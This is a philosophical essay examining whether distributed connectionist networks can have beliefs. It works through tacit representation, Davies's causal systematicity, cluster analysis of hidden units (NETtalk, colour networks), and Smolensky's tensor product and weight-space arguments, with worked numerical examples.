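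Ramsey asks us to imagine a purely mechanical explanation of some mental ability, without representations. It would have to describe inner machinery that produces the ability, but many researchers would say that this machinery implicitly represents the system's know-how, making the explanation representational after all. If no theory could fail to be representational, calling a theory representational is uninformative. Ramsey's chapter *Tacit representation and its problems* (2007) directs this complaint at connectionism in particular, because connectionists often infer from a network's dispositions that it tacitly represents some body of knowledge. *Metaphor and Truth*, Tonneau's (2011) review of the book, reports Ramsey's verdict that only the structured representations assumed in the computational theory of mind remain true to representationalism.

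Spitzer, by contrast, regards tacit representations as genuine. She takes from Fred Dretske the view that a state represents something only if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. Engineers designed a calculator's circuits to do arithmetic, so the circuits have a function, and Spitzer concludes that they carry information about how to do arithmetic. She says the same about female crickets, which find a mate partly because their tracheal tube is built to transmit the frequency of the male's song. In her view, this anatomy tacitly represents how to find a mate.

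The cricket example supports Ramsey's argument. The tube has the function of transmitting a certain sound, which is different from carrying information about how to find a mate. If we ignored this difference, we would have to say that lungs tacitly represent how to breathe. The case for tacit representation is stronger for Network A than for the cricket, because the network's inputs stand for sentences and its outputs for verdicts on them. But that case rests on what the whole network can do, and gives us no reason to think that any one of its states means that dogs have fur.

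### One mechanism for every bachelor

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a more demanding kind of tacit knowledge, which lies between explicit knowledge of a rule and behaviour that merely conforms to it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) illustrates mere conformity with a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit the rule that cats have pointy ears and dogs have floppy ones just as well as the rule that cats have slitted pupils and dogs have round ones. Saying that the network tacitly knows one of these rules means that the rule describes something inside the network that produces the answers.

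Davies's main requirement is *causal systematicity*. A system is causally systematic with respect to a pattern in its inferences if a single mechanism explains every inference that fits the pattern. In a passage Egan quotes, Davies writes, "Causal systematicity requires real commonality of process." The mechanism must take the system from premise to conclusion, and being involved at some point along the way is not enough. All of Network A's answers depend on the bias of its output unit, for instance, but that bias is not knowledge of anything the answers have in common.

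Egan gives the example of someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors and infers that both are unmarried. Two different systems could draw these inferences. One has a table with two rows, the first leading from "Oscar is a bachelor" to "Oscar is unmarried" and the second doing the same for Elmer. The other has a single mechanism that turns "*x* is a bachelor" into "*x* is unmarried" for any name in place of *x*. Its designer could have written this down as a rule or built it into the wiring.

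The two systems give the same answers about Oscar and Elmer, but they break down differently. We can delete the row about Oscar and leave the inference about Elmer intact, whereas damage to the single mechanism affects both inferences. If we introduce a third bachelor, Ned, the table has no row for him and so gives no answer. Davies would say only the system with the single mechanism tacitly knows that bachelors are unmarried. He thinks human thinkers resemble that system, because both of their inferences come from one capacity, mastery of the concept of a bachelor.

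A network can conform to a rule perfectly and still resemble the table. Smolensky describes a model, built with Riley, that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it always answers correctly, as though Ohm's law were written inside it. But its knowledge of the law is spread over many units, each standing for one permitted combination of changes in the circuit, and no single part seems to do for Ohm's law what the single mechanism does for bachelors. When given contradictory information, the network violates Ohm's law where it has to and satisfies as many of the other constraints as it can.

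### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

Davies thought that distributed networks typically fail his test, and the best-known illustration is Smolensky's discussion of coffee. At a 1984 conference, Pylyshyn suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. Smolensky imagined a network whose units stand for features such as *hot liquid*, *burnt odour* and *upright container with a handle*. The subtraction removes the container and leaves the hot liquid and the burnt odour, but it also leaves *brown liquid contacting porcelain*, which is a feature of coffee only when the coffee is in a cup.

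Starting with a can of coffee, or a tree with coffee on it, would have left a quite different remainder. Coffee on a tree is presumably neither hot nor liquid. According to Smolensky, the various coffee patterns have only a family resemblance, so nothing in the network functions like the word "coffee", which is the same in every sentence. In a symbolic system, a symbol's context is the other symbols around it, but in a network like this the context changes the symbol itself. If no single state is involved in every inference about coffee, the network has no common mechanism for those inferences and fails Davies's test.

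That conclusion does not follow from the family resemblance alone. Suppose coffee in a cup has the first and second of three features, coffee in a can has the second and third, and coffee on a tree has the first and third. No feature is present in all three cases. Suppose also that each feature is connected, with a weight of 1, to a further unit that switches on when its total input is above 1.5. This unit switches on for all three kinds of coffee and stays off for anything with only one of the features. If all the network's inferences about coffee went through this unit, they would have a common mechanism, even though the patterns that feed into it have no common part.

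Such a unit would have an obvious interpretation, which the 1990 argument rules out for the networks it covers, but a pattern over several units might play the same role. Smolensky thought that the similarities between the coffee patterns directly cause their similar effects, and that approximate sameness can have many of the effects that exact sameness has in a symbolic system. Whether this meets Davies's conditions depends on how similar two processes must be to count as one mechanism. Budding argues that transformer language models, at least, can meet them.

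### Davies's conclusion and Egan's reply

Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued from similar premises that distributed networks are bad theories of thought. Davies instead drew the eliminativist conclusion that we have no beliefs if our everyday conception of a thinker requires causal systematicity and distributed networks without it turn out to be the best account of our minds. He replied to those who find it beyond question that we have beliefs that only behaviourism could guarantee this, since any condition on what happens inside us is one we might fail to meet. Davies thought behaviourism itself hard to square with common sense, and suggested that he and many others would rather face up to eliminativism than accept it.

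Egan thinks this is a false choice, because everyday psychology can require beliefs to be inner causes without specifying a mechanism for them. She accepts that a person's inferences about bachelors come from a single capacity, mastery of the concept, but rejects Davies's further claim that this capacity must consist in a single computational state that operates in all those inferences. Everyday psychology includes almost no account of what it takes to master a concept. She remarks that, as far as everyday psychology is concerned, mastery might involve "mentally grasping objects in Platonic heaven". Egan suspects that Davies took his account of concepts from the computational theory of mind, which had been the received view for so long that philosophers had trouble distinguishing it from common sense.

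Her diagnosis is plausible, but the two-row table does conflict with common sense. A pupil who has memorised that Oscar and Elmer are unmarried, but is lost when we mention Ned, does not understand "bachelor". Egan can say that the pupil lacks the capacity because he fails with new cases, but that answer would not cover a table with a row for every man anyone could mention. Most of us would still hesitate to say that such a system had the concept, apparently because its correct answers are unconnected. So the everyday notion of a concept may well require some common source for these inferences. It is much less plausible that it requires exactly the same state every time, and a network whose coffee patterns overlap and have similar effects lies between the table and the single rule.

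### The kind of representation that belief requires

A network that passes Davies's test need not have propositional modularity. Davies requires one mechanism behind many inferences, whereas Ramsey and colleagues require a separate state for each belief. The two-row table meets their requirement but fails his because its entries about Oscar and Elmer are separate. A network might do the reverse if it had a single mechanism for inferring "unmarried" from "bachelor" but stored the information about who is a bachelor in superposed form.

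Implicit representation cannot supply separate states either, because a proposition that only follows from others has no state of its own. Tacit representation, as Dennett describes it, also cannot supply them, since it belongs to the calculator's circuits or the network's weights as a whole. Propositional modularity therefore requires explicit representation, though only in a fairly weak sense. Steiner gives a suitable definition, on which a content is explicit at a given time if there is a distinct structure whose occurrence at that time has the function of carrying it. The structure need not resemble a sentence or stay in one place, and it can share some of its units with another structure, but not all of them. Steiner concludes that contents superposed in the same weights are not explicit.

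Ramsey and colleagues can consistently say that the weights encode propositions and that no part of the network represents one, because they mean that the network has tacit representations but no explicit ones. They then claim that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular proposition affected an answer. This is the weak point, as Egan objected. Steiner thinks that contents stored in weights can have effects without being explicit. To rule this out, Ramsey and colleagues need something like Fodor's principle, "No intentional causation without explicit representation."

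Fodor applied this principle only to thoughts involved in producing behaviour. The 1990 argument applies it to weights, which hold everything the network has learned, whether or not it is in use. The examples of Alice and Clouseau support Fodor's version because they concern which belief or desire was at work on a particular occasion. They give much less support to the claim that beliefs must also be explicit while idle.

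Ramsey's later view suggests a simpler argument for eliminativism. If tacit storage is not representation, Network A contains no belief that dogs have fur, because nothing stored in it has that content. It then no longer matters whether the network's contents are separable. But this argument needs an agreed standard for what counts as a representation, and *Representation Reconsidered* treats representation as a cluster of different notions, probably with no defining essence. The argument would also undermine the 1990 paper's central comparison, which was meant to be between two memories that store the same propositions in different ways.

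## Clusters of hidden-unit activity as belief-like states

Ramsey and colleagues compared networks weight by weight and unit by unit, and found nothing that two networks storing the same proposition had to have in common. Andy Clark replied in "Connectionist Minds" (1990) that this was the wrong level of comparison. Networks with very different weights can sort their inputs into the same groups, which researchers can find with a statistical method, cluster analysis. When they do, describing the groups may reveal real kinds that a unit-by-unit description misses.

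### How cluster analysis works

A researcher trains a network, fixes its weights and presents each input again. For each input, she records the activations of the hidden units, which locate a point in a space with one dimension per unit. She then measures the straight-line distances between the points and merges the two nearest into a group. She keeps merging the next nearest points or groups until only one group remains, and records the merges as a tree.

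Suppose a network has two hidden units, and five speech sounds produce these activations:

| Sound | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| *e* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *b* | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| *p* | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| *s* | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The vowels *a* and *e* are only 0.10 apart, so they merge first. The consonants *b* and *p* merge next, at 0.20. Then *s* joins them, at an average distance of 0.33. The vowels and the consonants merge last, at an average distance of 0.85.

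The method builds a tree from any set of points, even random ones, so the tree by itself is not evidence of real groups. Here, the jump from 0.33 to 0.85 suggests that there are two. The researcher still has to work out what the inputs in each group have in common, and she may notice only the kinds of property she was looking for.

Cluster analysis does remove one problem with comparing Networks A and B, which is that a single network has 384 versions with different-looking weights. Reordering the hidden units only reorders the coordinates of each point. Reversing a unit turns activations of 0.2 and 0.3 into 0.8 and 0.7, which are still 0.1 apart. The distances between points therefore stay the same, so all 384 versions have the same cluster tree.

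### What NETtalk's hidden units did

The best-known application of the method is to NETtalk, the pronunciation network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. NETtalk received seven letters at a time and was trained to produce the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. Each of the seven letter positions had 29 input units, 26 for the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. The network had 18,629 weights and thresholds, about 250 times as many as Network A.

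One version learned from 1,024 words of a first-grade child's recorded speech. At first it produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. After fifty passes through the words, it chose the right sound 95% of the time. Without further training, it was right 78% of the time on the next 439 words from the same child, so it had learned more than the pronunciations of the words it was trained on.

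Researchers used cluster analysis to find NETtalk's distinction between vowels and consonants, and Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, reports that it also showed finer groupings by type of sound. More important for Clark's purposes, Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that different networks with the same performance could "differ completely at the levels of synaptic strengths and single-unit responses". Yet their cluster analyses were similar, and showed similar internal representations of how letters correspond to sounds.

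Some of that similarity probably came from the training signal. Of the 26 output units, 21 stood for features of articulation such as voicing and vowel height, and the other five for stress and syllable boundaries. Only vowels have a vowel height, so the correct outputs already largely separated vowels from consonants. Shea overlooks this when he describes each output unit as standing for one speech sound and concludes that the hidden layer drew a distinction that the outputs did not mark at all.

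A better example is a network that Jeffrey Elman trained in 1990 to predict the next word in a text. Its inputs were arbitrary codes for words, and it was given no explicit information about grammar. Its hidden-unit activity nevertheless separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and, among the animate nouns, words for humans from words for animals.

### Measuring what two networks share

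Comparing two trees by eye requires judgement. Shea describes a more exact comparison that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell published in 2000. They trained networks to classify 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, using 96, 12, 5 or 1 input units, and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten.

For each trained network, Laakso and Cottrell measured the distance between the hidden patterns for every pair of samples, 196,251 distances in all. They ranked the pairs from nearest to farthest and scored how well the rankings from two networks agreed, from −1 for perfect disagreement to +1 for perfect agreement. Because the score uses only rankings, they could compare a network with three hidden units to one with ten. Agreement was high between all the networks with at least three hidden units, regardless of how they encoded the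 colours.

The task guarantees some of this agreement. If the samples are spread evenly over five colours, about a fifth of the pairs share a colour, and a network that has to give both samples the same answer will tend to place them close together. But the task does not determine whether a given red is nearer to purple than to green. Laakso and Cottrell also found no such agreement between the input codes, so the networks did not simply copy an arrangement from their inputs. And Shea cites other work in which networks trained on a single task arranged their hidden patterns quite differently, so training on the same task does not always produce agreement.

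Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore denied that such a measure could show that two networks have the same content. If every hidden unit adds a dimension of meaning, a network with an extra unit must represent something extra, just as "wet, drinkable and H₂O" is a fuller description than "wet and drinkable". This is a good objection to anyone who gives each unit its own meaning, but it does not affect Clark's argument, which assigns meaning to clusters of activity.

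The colour networks are therefore a counterexample to one inference in the 1990 paper, that if networks' weights have nothing obvious in common, the networks have nothing in common that a science could describe. They are less helpful for understanding people, because all the networks learned from the same 627 samples, whereas two people who believe that dogs have fur have usually met different dogs. Francisco Calvo Garzón objected in 2003 that networks trained on different samples would arrange their patterns differently. Shea answers that two groups can represent the same property even if they have different neighbours, and treats a high score as sufficient but not necessary for two groups to have the same content. That seems right, but a psychologist then needs another way to tell when two people's groups have the same content.

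### How a cluster gets its content

Clark also needed to explain why these groups represent anything. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) complained that Clark made claims about representation in almost every chapter of *Associative Engines* without saying what representation was. Stich asked which features of a network represent, and what they represent. If a hidden pattern represents something after training, when did it start? Does it represent better as training goes on? Can it ever misrepresent?

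Shea answers most of these questions in his thesis, and he later defended representation in connectionist networks in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007). He proposes that clusters carry the content in a hidden layer. A cluster is a region where the patterns for correctly classified inputs lie close together. When an input's pattern falls in a cluster, the network represents that input as having a certain property. The property must be common to the inputs in that cluster, distinguish them from inputs in other clusters, and be relevant to the network's task.

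Shea justifies attributing content to clusters by pointing to how trained networks handle new inputs. The input code for a new word may match nothing in the training set, so a list of past inputs and outputs cannot explain why the network pronounces it correctly. In several networks, new inputs produced activity patterns within existing clusters. Shea argues that we can explain the success only by saying that the new inputs share a relevant property with the old ones, and that the cluster tracks this property.

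The same reasoning explains failures. In an often repeated but unpublished story, a network learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks, then failed completely on new photographs. The original tank photographs had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the light. If a sound that is not a vowel falls in NETtalk's vowel cluster, NETtalk misrepresents it as a vowel. Such explanations are a reasonable answer to the worry, which Stich attributes to William Ramsey, that talk of representation explains nothing in connectionist theories.

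On Shea's account, a network with random weights has no clusters, so its hidden layer represents nothing. He says less about Stich's question of degree. Clusters form gradually, but Shea identifies them by the inputs a network gets right once training is over. People keep learning all their lives, so there is no obvious moment to draw the boundaries of their clusters.

The clusters also have only derived content, because what they represent depends on what the outputs represent, which in these networks depends on the experimenter. Shea suggests that in an animal, evolution or learning from reward could play the experimenter's role.

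### Whether clusters are causes

For each input, a network has one exact pattern of hidden-unit activity, and that pattern together with the weights produces the output. The network does not also receive the information that the pattern falls in the vowel cluster. So a cluster could be a convenient summary for the researcher that has no causal role in the network.

Shea compares clusters to the 0s and 1s in a computer. In his example, a circuit treats every voltage below 1.4 volts as a 0 and every higher voltage as a 1. Some exact voltage is always present, but we still accept that it makes a difference whether a 0 or a 1 is stored. Similarly, nearby hidden patterns give the next layer similar inputs, so it tends to respond to them in the same way.

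However, engineers design a computer so that small differences in voltage won't matter, and nobody designs a network's clusters. Shea admits that a small distance may matter more in one region than in another. A large distance may also not matter at all. In the two-unit solution to Network A's task described earlier, the sixteen sentences produce only three hidden patterns:

| Sentences | Hidden pattern | Output |
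|---|---|---|
| Four false ones about dogs and cats | (0, 0) | false |
| Ten true ones | (1, 0) | true |
| Two false ones about fish | (1, 1) | false |

The two false groups are 1.41 apart and produce the same output, while each is only 1 away from the true group, which produces a different output. Distance alone is therefore a misleading guide to how the output unit will respond. Shea suggests correcting for this by measuring how much difference a distance makes to the next layer. With that correction, clusters seem no less causal than 0s and 1s. If a different pattern from the same cluster would have led to the same output, and a pattern from another cluster would not, then the cluster made the difference to the output.

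Shea also describes an experiment that could test this. A researcher would alter the weights to subtract from every hidden pattern its component in the direction of one cluster. If the cluster matters, the network should do no better than chance on inputs whose patterns used to fall in that cluster, and nearly as well as before on the rest. Ordinary damage is a poor test because it doesn't target any particular cluster. Sejnowski and Rosenberg randomly shifted NETtalk's weights, which had an average magnitude of 0.8, by up to 0.5, and the network's performance hardly changed.

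### Recognising a vowel and remembering where the keys are

If an experiment of that kind succeeded, Clark would have an example of a separate state with content and effects in a network that the 1990 argument was supposed to cover. The argument does not cover networks whose individual units are meaningful, but a network can have meaningful clusters without such units, because a cluster is a range of patterns over the whole hidden layer. The experiment would not settle whether such a state could be a belief.

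Shea thinks that a cluster represents a whole proposition, and not just a category such as *vowel*, because it can be true or false of the current input. But the proposition always has the form "this has property P", where "this" can only mean whatever the network is processing. This restricts what the clusters in Network A can represent. The network's inputs are sentences, so by Shea's rule the middle group in the table represents only that the current sentence is true, whatever the sentence is about.

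Finer clusters would not solve this problem, because people can think about things that are not in front of them. Henry may remember that his keys are in the refrigerator while looking at neither, and Clouseau thinks about the hotel while the butler is standing in front of him. Shea recognises this limit and says that his account does not extend to representations made up of concepts. A person can learn that dogs bark by connecting two concepts she already has, whereas a network of this kind has to develop a new cluster to represent anything new. The clusters also do not divide into beliefs and desires. Shea compares them to the slap of a beaver's tail, which, according to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, means both that there is danger and that other beavers should dive.

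Clusters are therefore good candidates for the states involved in recognising things, and Shea expects them to feed into a separate conceptual system in the human mind. In *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Shea (2021) similarly regards basic deep networks as large collections of dispositions to produce particular outputs for particular inputs. He thinks they are good models of what people do automatically, but that human-like intelligence requires more. If a conceptual system holds our beliefs, the 1990 argument has to be about that system, and we cannot tell from clusters in the networks that feed it whether its beliefs are separate states.

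Clusters also last no longer than other activation patterns. NETtalk's tendency to return to its vowel cluster does last, but according to Shea this is a property of the whole system, including all its weights, and not of any smaller part. So as an account of standing belief, the cluster proposal has the same difficulty as the proposal that beliefs are dispositions to produce activation patterns. Smolensky also wanted to show that networks with the same belief have something in common, but he looked for it in the weights.

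Shea nevertheless argues briefly against eliminativism, which he defines as the claim that the contents of our mental states will turn out to be quite unlike those that everyday psychology ascribes. He attributes this claim to the habit of interpreting hidden units one at a time. A single unit may respond to a strange mixture of inputs, but clusters tend to represent familiar things, such as vowels and colours. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that networks have only unfamiliar contents, but Ramsey and colleagues would say that even a network with perfectly familiar contents has no beliefs if it does not hold those contents as separate states.

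### Clark's second thoughts

By the time of *Dealing in Futures*, Clark had become more cautious about clusters. He still thought that if a creature behaved as intelligently as we do and had a region of its activation space devoted to the fact that a mouse is eating sesame seeds, it would be hard to deny that something in it corresponded to that belief. But he thought it unrealistic to expect one network to have a region for such an everyday content. Brain damage can leave people with isolated and very curious deficits, which suggested to him that many specialised networks each handle an unintuitive fragment of what we call recognising a face or knowing a person. Saying that someone has a belief would then be a comment on the skills of the whole person, and the belief need not be any particular state inside her.

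According to Stich, *Associative Engines* rejects the idea that everyday psychology must treat beliefs as straightforward causes. This protects belief from discoveries about networks, but gives up the causal role that clusters were supposed to provide. Clark did not want to count a giant look-up table or a body controlled by Martians as a believer, so he added two conditions. To grasp a concept, someone must be able to judge that she has misapplied it in the past, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve it. Stich doubted that his cat could make such a judgement, though he knew that many of his relatives would insist that it has beliefs. The conditions also don't help us determine which of her two reasons for going to the office Alice acted on, because she can recognise her mistakes and is conscious of both reasons.

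## Tensor products and what networks with the same belief have in common

Clark's clusters answer a different part of the 1990 argument from the one about which belief Clouseau used. Ramsey and colleagues point out that Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur. If we trained another network on the same sentences plus or minus a few, it would store that information too, and would differ from A and B as much as they differ from each other. We could train endlessly many such networks, and Ramsey and colleagues claim that they share no projectable feature that connectionist theory can describe. To a connectionist, the networks that might model someone who believes that dogs have fur are therefore "a chaotically disjunctive set", which we can describe only by listing its members. Common sense treats the people who share a belief as a real psychological kind, and so does the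 semantic network model, in which they all have the same node.

The paper credits Fodor with this way of putting the conflict, which is a little surprising because he argued in 1974 that the members of a psychological kind may have nothing physical in common, just as coins, cheques and strings of shells can all be money. On that view, physical differences among its members don't threaten a kind as long as some higher-level science has laws about that kind. But Ramsey and colleagues restrict their argument to networks that compete with other psychological theories. If the psychology itself is stated in terms of weights and activations, there is no higher level at which the believers might turn out to be alike.

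A lot depends on what counts as part of connectionist theory. If it contains only lists of weights, Ramsey and colleagues are right almost trivially. But connectionists also have mathematical ways of describing whole patterns of activity and whole sets of weights, and these might show something that is hard to see in the lists. Smolensky developed some of the most important methods.

### Roles and fillers

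Smolensky was responding to a different attack. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought is *systematic*, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think others that have the same parts. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) gives the example of "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". No mind could understand this sentence without also being able to understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". This is easy to explain in a symbolic system, which builds both thoughts from the same symbols. It is harder to explain why a network that can represent one should be able to represent the other.

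*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) begins with how networks usually represent structures with parts. NETtalk has a separate group of input units for each letter position, as Network A does for the subject and the predicate. Smolensky compares these groups to the registers of a computer and finds them unnatural in a connectionist model. Even if the pattern within a group is distributed, the group is a fixed place for one part of the structure. He wanted a code that distributes both the parts and their positions.

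He calls the code a *tensor product representation*. A structure has *roles*, such as the one who chases and the one being chased, and each role has a *filler*, such as a cat or a dog. Every role and every filler has its own vector, which is a list of numbers. To put a filler in a role, we multiply each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector and arrange the results in a table, with a row for each number in the filler's vector and a column for each number in the role's. This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗. To represent the whole structure, we add up the tables:

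*T* = *f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …

where *f* is a filler and *r* its role. Each entry in *T* is the activation of one unit.

Suppose cat is (1, 0), dog is (0, 1), the agent role is (1, 1) and the patient role is (1, −1). Four units can then represent any sentence about one of these animals chasing another.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cat as agent | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Dog as patient | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
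| *Sum:* "cat chases dog" | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

"Dog chases cat" has different rows, (1, −1) and (1, 1), so the code distinguishes the two sentences although they have the same parts.

We can also work out who is doing the chasing. If the role vectors are at right angles to each other, we recover the filler of a role by multiplying *T* by that role's vector and dividing by the vector's product with itself:

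*f*ᵢ = *T r*ᵢ / (*r*ᵢ · *r*ᵢ)

The agent vector's product with itself is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, so we multiply by half the agent vector, (½, ½). For "cat chases dog", the first row gives ½ + ½ = 1 and the second gives ½ − ½ = 0. The result is (1, 0), or cat. Half the patient vector, (½, −½), gives (0, 1), or dog. The dog vector has no effect on the first calculation because the product of the agent and patient vectors is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

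The role vectors don't have to be at right angles. We can still recover the fillers exactly, using slightly different multipliers, as long as no role vector is a combination of the others. But vectors of two numbers have room for only two such roles. If we added a role for the place of the chase and gave it the vector (1, 0), our calculation for the agent would return cat plus half of whatever filled the place role. Smolensky says that an overloaded representation "saturates gracefully", meaning that it loses accuracy as the structure grows but doesn't suddenly fail.

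In this example each animal still has its own row of units, because the filler vectors each contain a zero. If cat is instead (1, 1) and dog is (1, −1), with the same roles, then cat as agent has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), dog as patient has (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and "cat chases dog" has (2, 0) and (0, 2). All four units help to represent both animals, including the two at 0, where contributions of 1 and −1 cancel. No row or column of the table matches the vector for cat, but multiplying the table by half the agent vector still gives (1, 1), which is cat.

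Smolensky's method gives a worked-out example of the kind of hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues conceded might exist, at least for momentary activation patterns. They had asked for evidence that such a code was likely, and the method helps less with that, because the network's builder chooses the vectors. Smolensky thought in 1990 that existing learning methods were too weak for a network to discover how to represent language on its own. So the method does not show that training gave Network A a code like this.

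### What two codes can share

Suppose one network uses the first set of filler vectors and another uses the second. For "cat chases dog", the first network's units have the values 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the second's have 2, 0, 0 and 2, so no unit has the same value in both. But in each network, the patterns for "cat chases dog" and "dog chases cat" add up to the same total as the patterns for "cat chases cat" and "dog chases dog". This equality holds whatever vectors we choose for the animals and the roles, and four patterns picked at random would almost never satisfy it. The networks therefore share a feature that we can describe in terms of patterns of activity, without mentioning any particular unit.

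However, this feature shows only that the two networks can represent the same four sentences in the same way, not that they agree on whether any of them is true. A network might have the same pattern for "cat chases dog" whether it then judges the sentence true or false.

The equation also reveals a problem with storing beliefs by adding their patterns together. A memory containing "cat chases dog" and "dog chases cat" would be identical to one containing "cat chases cat" and "dog chases dog". Smolensky's method allows nesting, so we can avoid this by treating each whole proposition as a filler and giving it its own role vector as a label. If the labels are at right angles, we can recover each proposition exactly. We can also subtract one without changing the others, even though every unit helps to store all of them. Such a memory could lose one belief at a time, as Henry does when he forgets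 where the keys are.

### Fodor and McLaughlin on recovered constituents

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product cannot have effects in the way the parts of a symbolic structure can. When someone writes "the cat chases the dog", the word "cat" is on the page, and a reader or a machine can respond to it. In a tensor product, no separate part stands for the cat. We can recover that part by a calculation, but until the network performs the calculation, the part isn't there to have any effect, and only the activations of the units affect what happens next.

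This objection is serious because the same table can be split in endlessly many ways. The table with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) is the sum of the tables for cat as agent and dog as patient, but it is also the sum of a table with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (0, 2). If a shelf collapses under ten kilograms of books, the fact that ten is seven plus three doesn't show that a seven-kilogram book helped to break it. A defender of tensor products needs a reason to say that the network is responding to the tables for cat as agent and dog as patient, and not to some other pair with the same sum.

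One possible reason is that some operations on the whole pattern make sense only in terms of roles and fillers. To turn "cat chases dog" into "dog chases cat", a network can reverse the sign of the second number in each row. In the first code, (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (1, −1) and (1, 1). In the second, (2, 0) and (0, 2) become (2, 0) and (0, −2). The same operation works for any two fillers, and the network never produces a separate pattern for the cat. Smolensky had this sort of processing in mind when he wanted the basic operations on symbolic structures to be mathematical relations between patterns, not steps in a long serial computation.

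We can explain why reversing those signs works for every pair of animals by saying that it exchanges the agent and patient roles. If we left out the roles, its success would look like a series of coincidences. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the network only reverses signs, and that the exchange of roles is our description of the result. That seems right about the causes inside the network. But an explanation can need a fact about structure even if the structure has no separable parts, and a psychologist would want to explain why one operation works for every pair.

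It is less clear that this answers the original challenge about systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn think systematicity is a basic feature of thought that any theory of the mind should predict. A network that uses tensor products will be systematic, but networks don't have to use them. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (Lormand 1991) defends Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against Smolensky and several other critics. Smolensky's answer to Fodor and McLaughlin ran to 67 pages, and *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (McLaughlin 1997) had space for only a partial reply.

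The argument about belief depends on whether whole propositions, rather than concepts such as *cat*, can have separate effects. Suppose Clouseau's memory stores the proposition about the hotel and the proposition about the train as a labelled sum. If the rest of the network responds to the sum as a whole, Fodor and McLaughlin's objection applies, and neither proposition has effects of its own. If the network first recovers the proposition about the hotel, the recovered pattern can have its own effects. But that pattern is an occurrent state, so the stored belief would have its effects as Egan suggests standing beliefs do, by producing an active one.

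### Belief as one half of weight space

People who share a belief still share it when none of them is thinking about it, so whatever their networks have in common should be among the networks' lasting features. Smolensky discussed what such networks share in "On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology: A Case for Belief" (1995). As the title suggests, he held that connectionist psychology has its own projectable predicates, which can be used to defend belief.

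A single threshold unit, much simpler than Network A, can show how very different weights can have something in common. Suppose the unit has two inputs and outputs "true" when their weighted total is above ½ and "false" otherwise. The input (1, 1) encodes the proposition *p*, and (1, −1) encodes the proposition *q*. The total for *p* is then the sum of the two weights, and the total for *q* is the first weight minus the second.

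| Weights | Total for *p* | Total for *q* | Judges *p* | Judges *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 1 | 0 | true | false |
| (3, −2) | 1 | 5 | true | true |
| (−2, 3) | 1 | −5 | true | false |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | false | true |

The second and third units look like opposites, since each has a positive weight where the other has a negative one. Yet both judge *p* true, and for the same reason, which is that their weights add up to more than ½. If we draw every possible pair of weights as a point on a sheet of paper, the points that satisfy this condition are all those on one side of a straight line. With more inputs, the sheet becomes a space with more dimensions, called *weight space*, and the line becomes a flat boundary that divides the space in two. In general, a unit with weights *w* and threshold *θ* judges the proposition with input code *x* to be true if and only if

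*w* · *x* > *θ*

So for these simple networks, "judges *p* true" corresponds to a condition on the weights that anyone can state in the language of connectionist theory. The colour networks that Laakso and Cottrell compared had already shown that networks with different weights can have similar patterns of activity. The threshold unit shows that the weights themselves can also have something in common, even when they look different.

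### Whether the region is a real kind

Being on the same side of the line is not enough to make units a real kind, because any classification, or any arbitrary combination of classifications, picks out some set of weights. For example, the units that classify *p* as true and *q* as false also occupy a region, but we have no everyday name for them because we have no use for one. A projectable predicate has to support further predictions about the things it applies to.

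The half of weight space for *p* supports a few generalizations. If we average the weights of any two units that judge *p* true, the resulting unit does too. For example, averaging (3, −2) and (−2, 3) gives (½, ½). We can also predict forgetting. The first three units in the table have the same total for *p*, so if we disturb their weights at random in the same way, each has the same chance that its total will fall to ½ or below and it will no longer judge *p* true. A psychologist could predict this chance from the total, without knowing the individual weights. This is close to the law that people who hear that the policeman arrested the hippie will remember it with a certain probability.

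Smolensky also offers a comparison with physics, where there are a limited number of particle species in continuous spaces of possible states. A continuous weight space could likewise contain distinct psychological kinds. But the particle species have symmetries, which physicists describe mathematically, and physicists wouldn't recognise a new species just because someone had drawn a boundary in the space. The region for *p* needs more laws than the two above to be the sort of kind that common-sense psychology posits.

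In everyday psychology, a belief has many different effects. Someone who believes that the train will be late may walk more slowly, phone a friend, and decide that she has time for coffee. The condition on the weights guarantees only that a unit outputs "true" when it receives *p*. It doesn't determine how that output would affect behavior or further inference. The region is therefore closer to the set of people who would say "yes" if asked about *p* than to the set of people who believe it.

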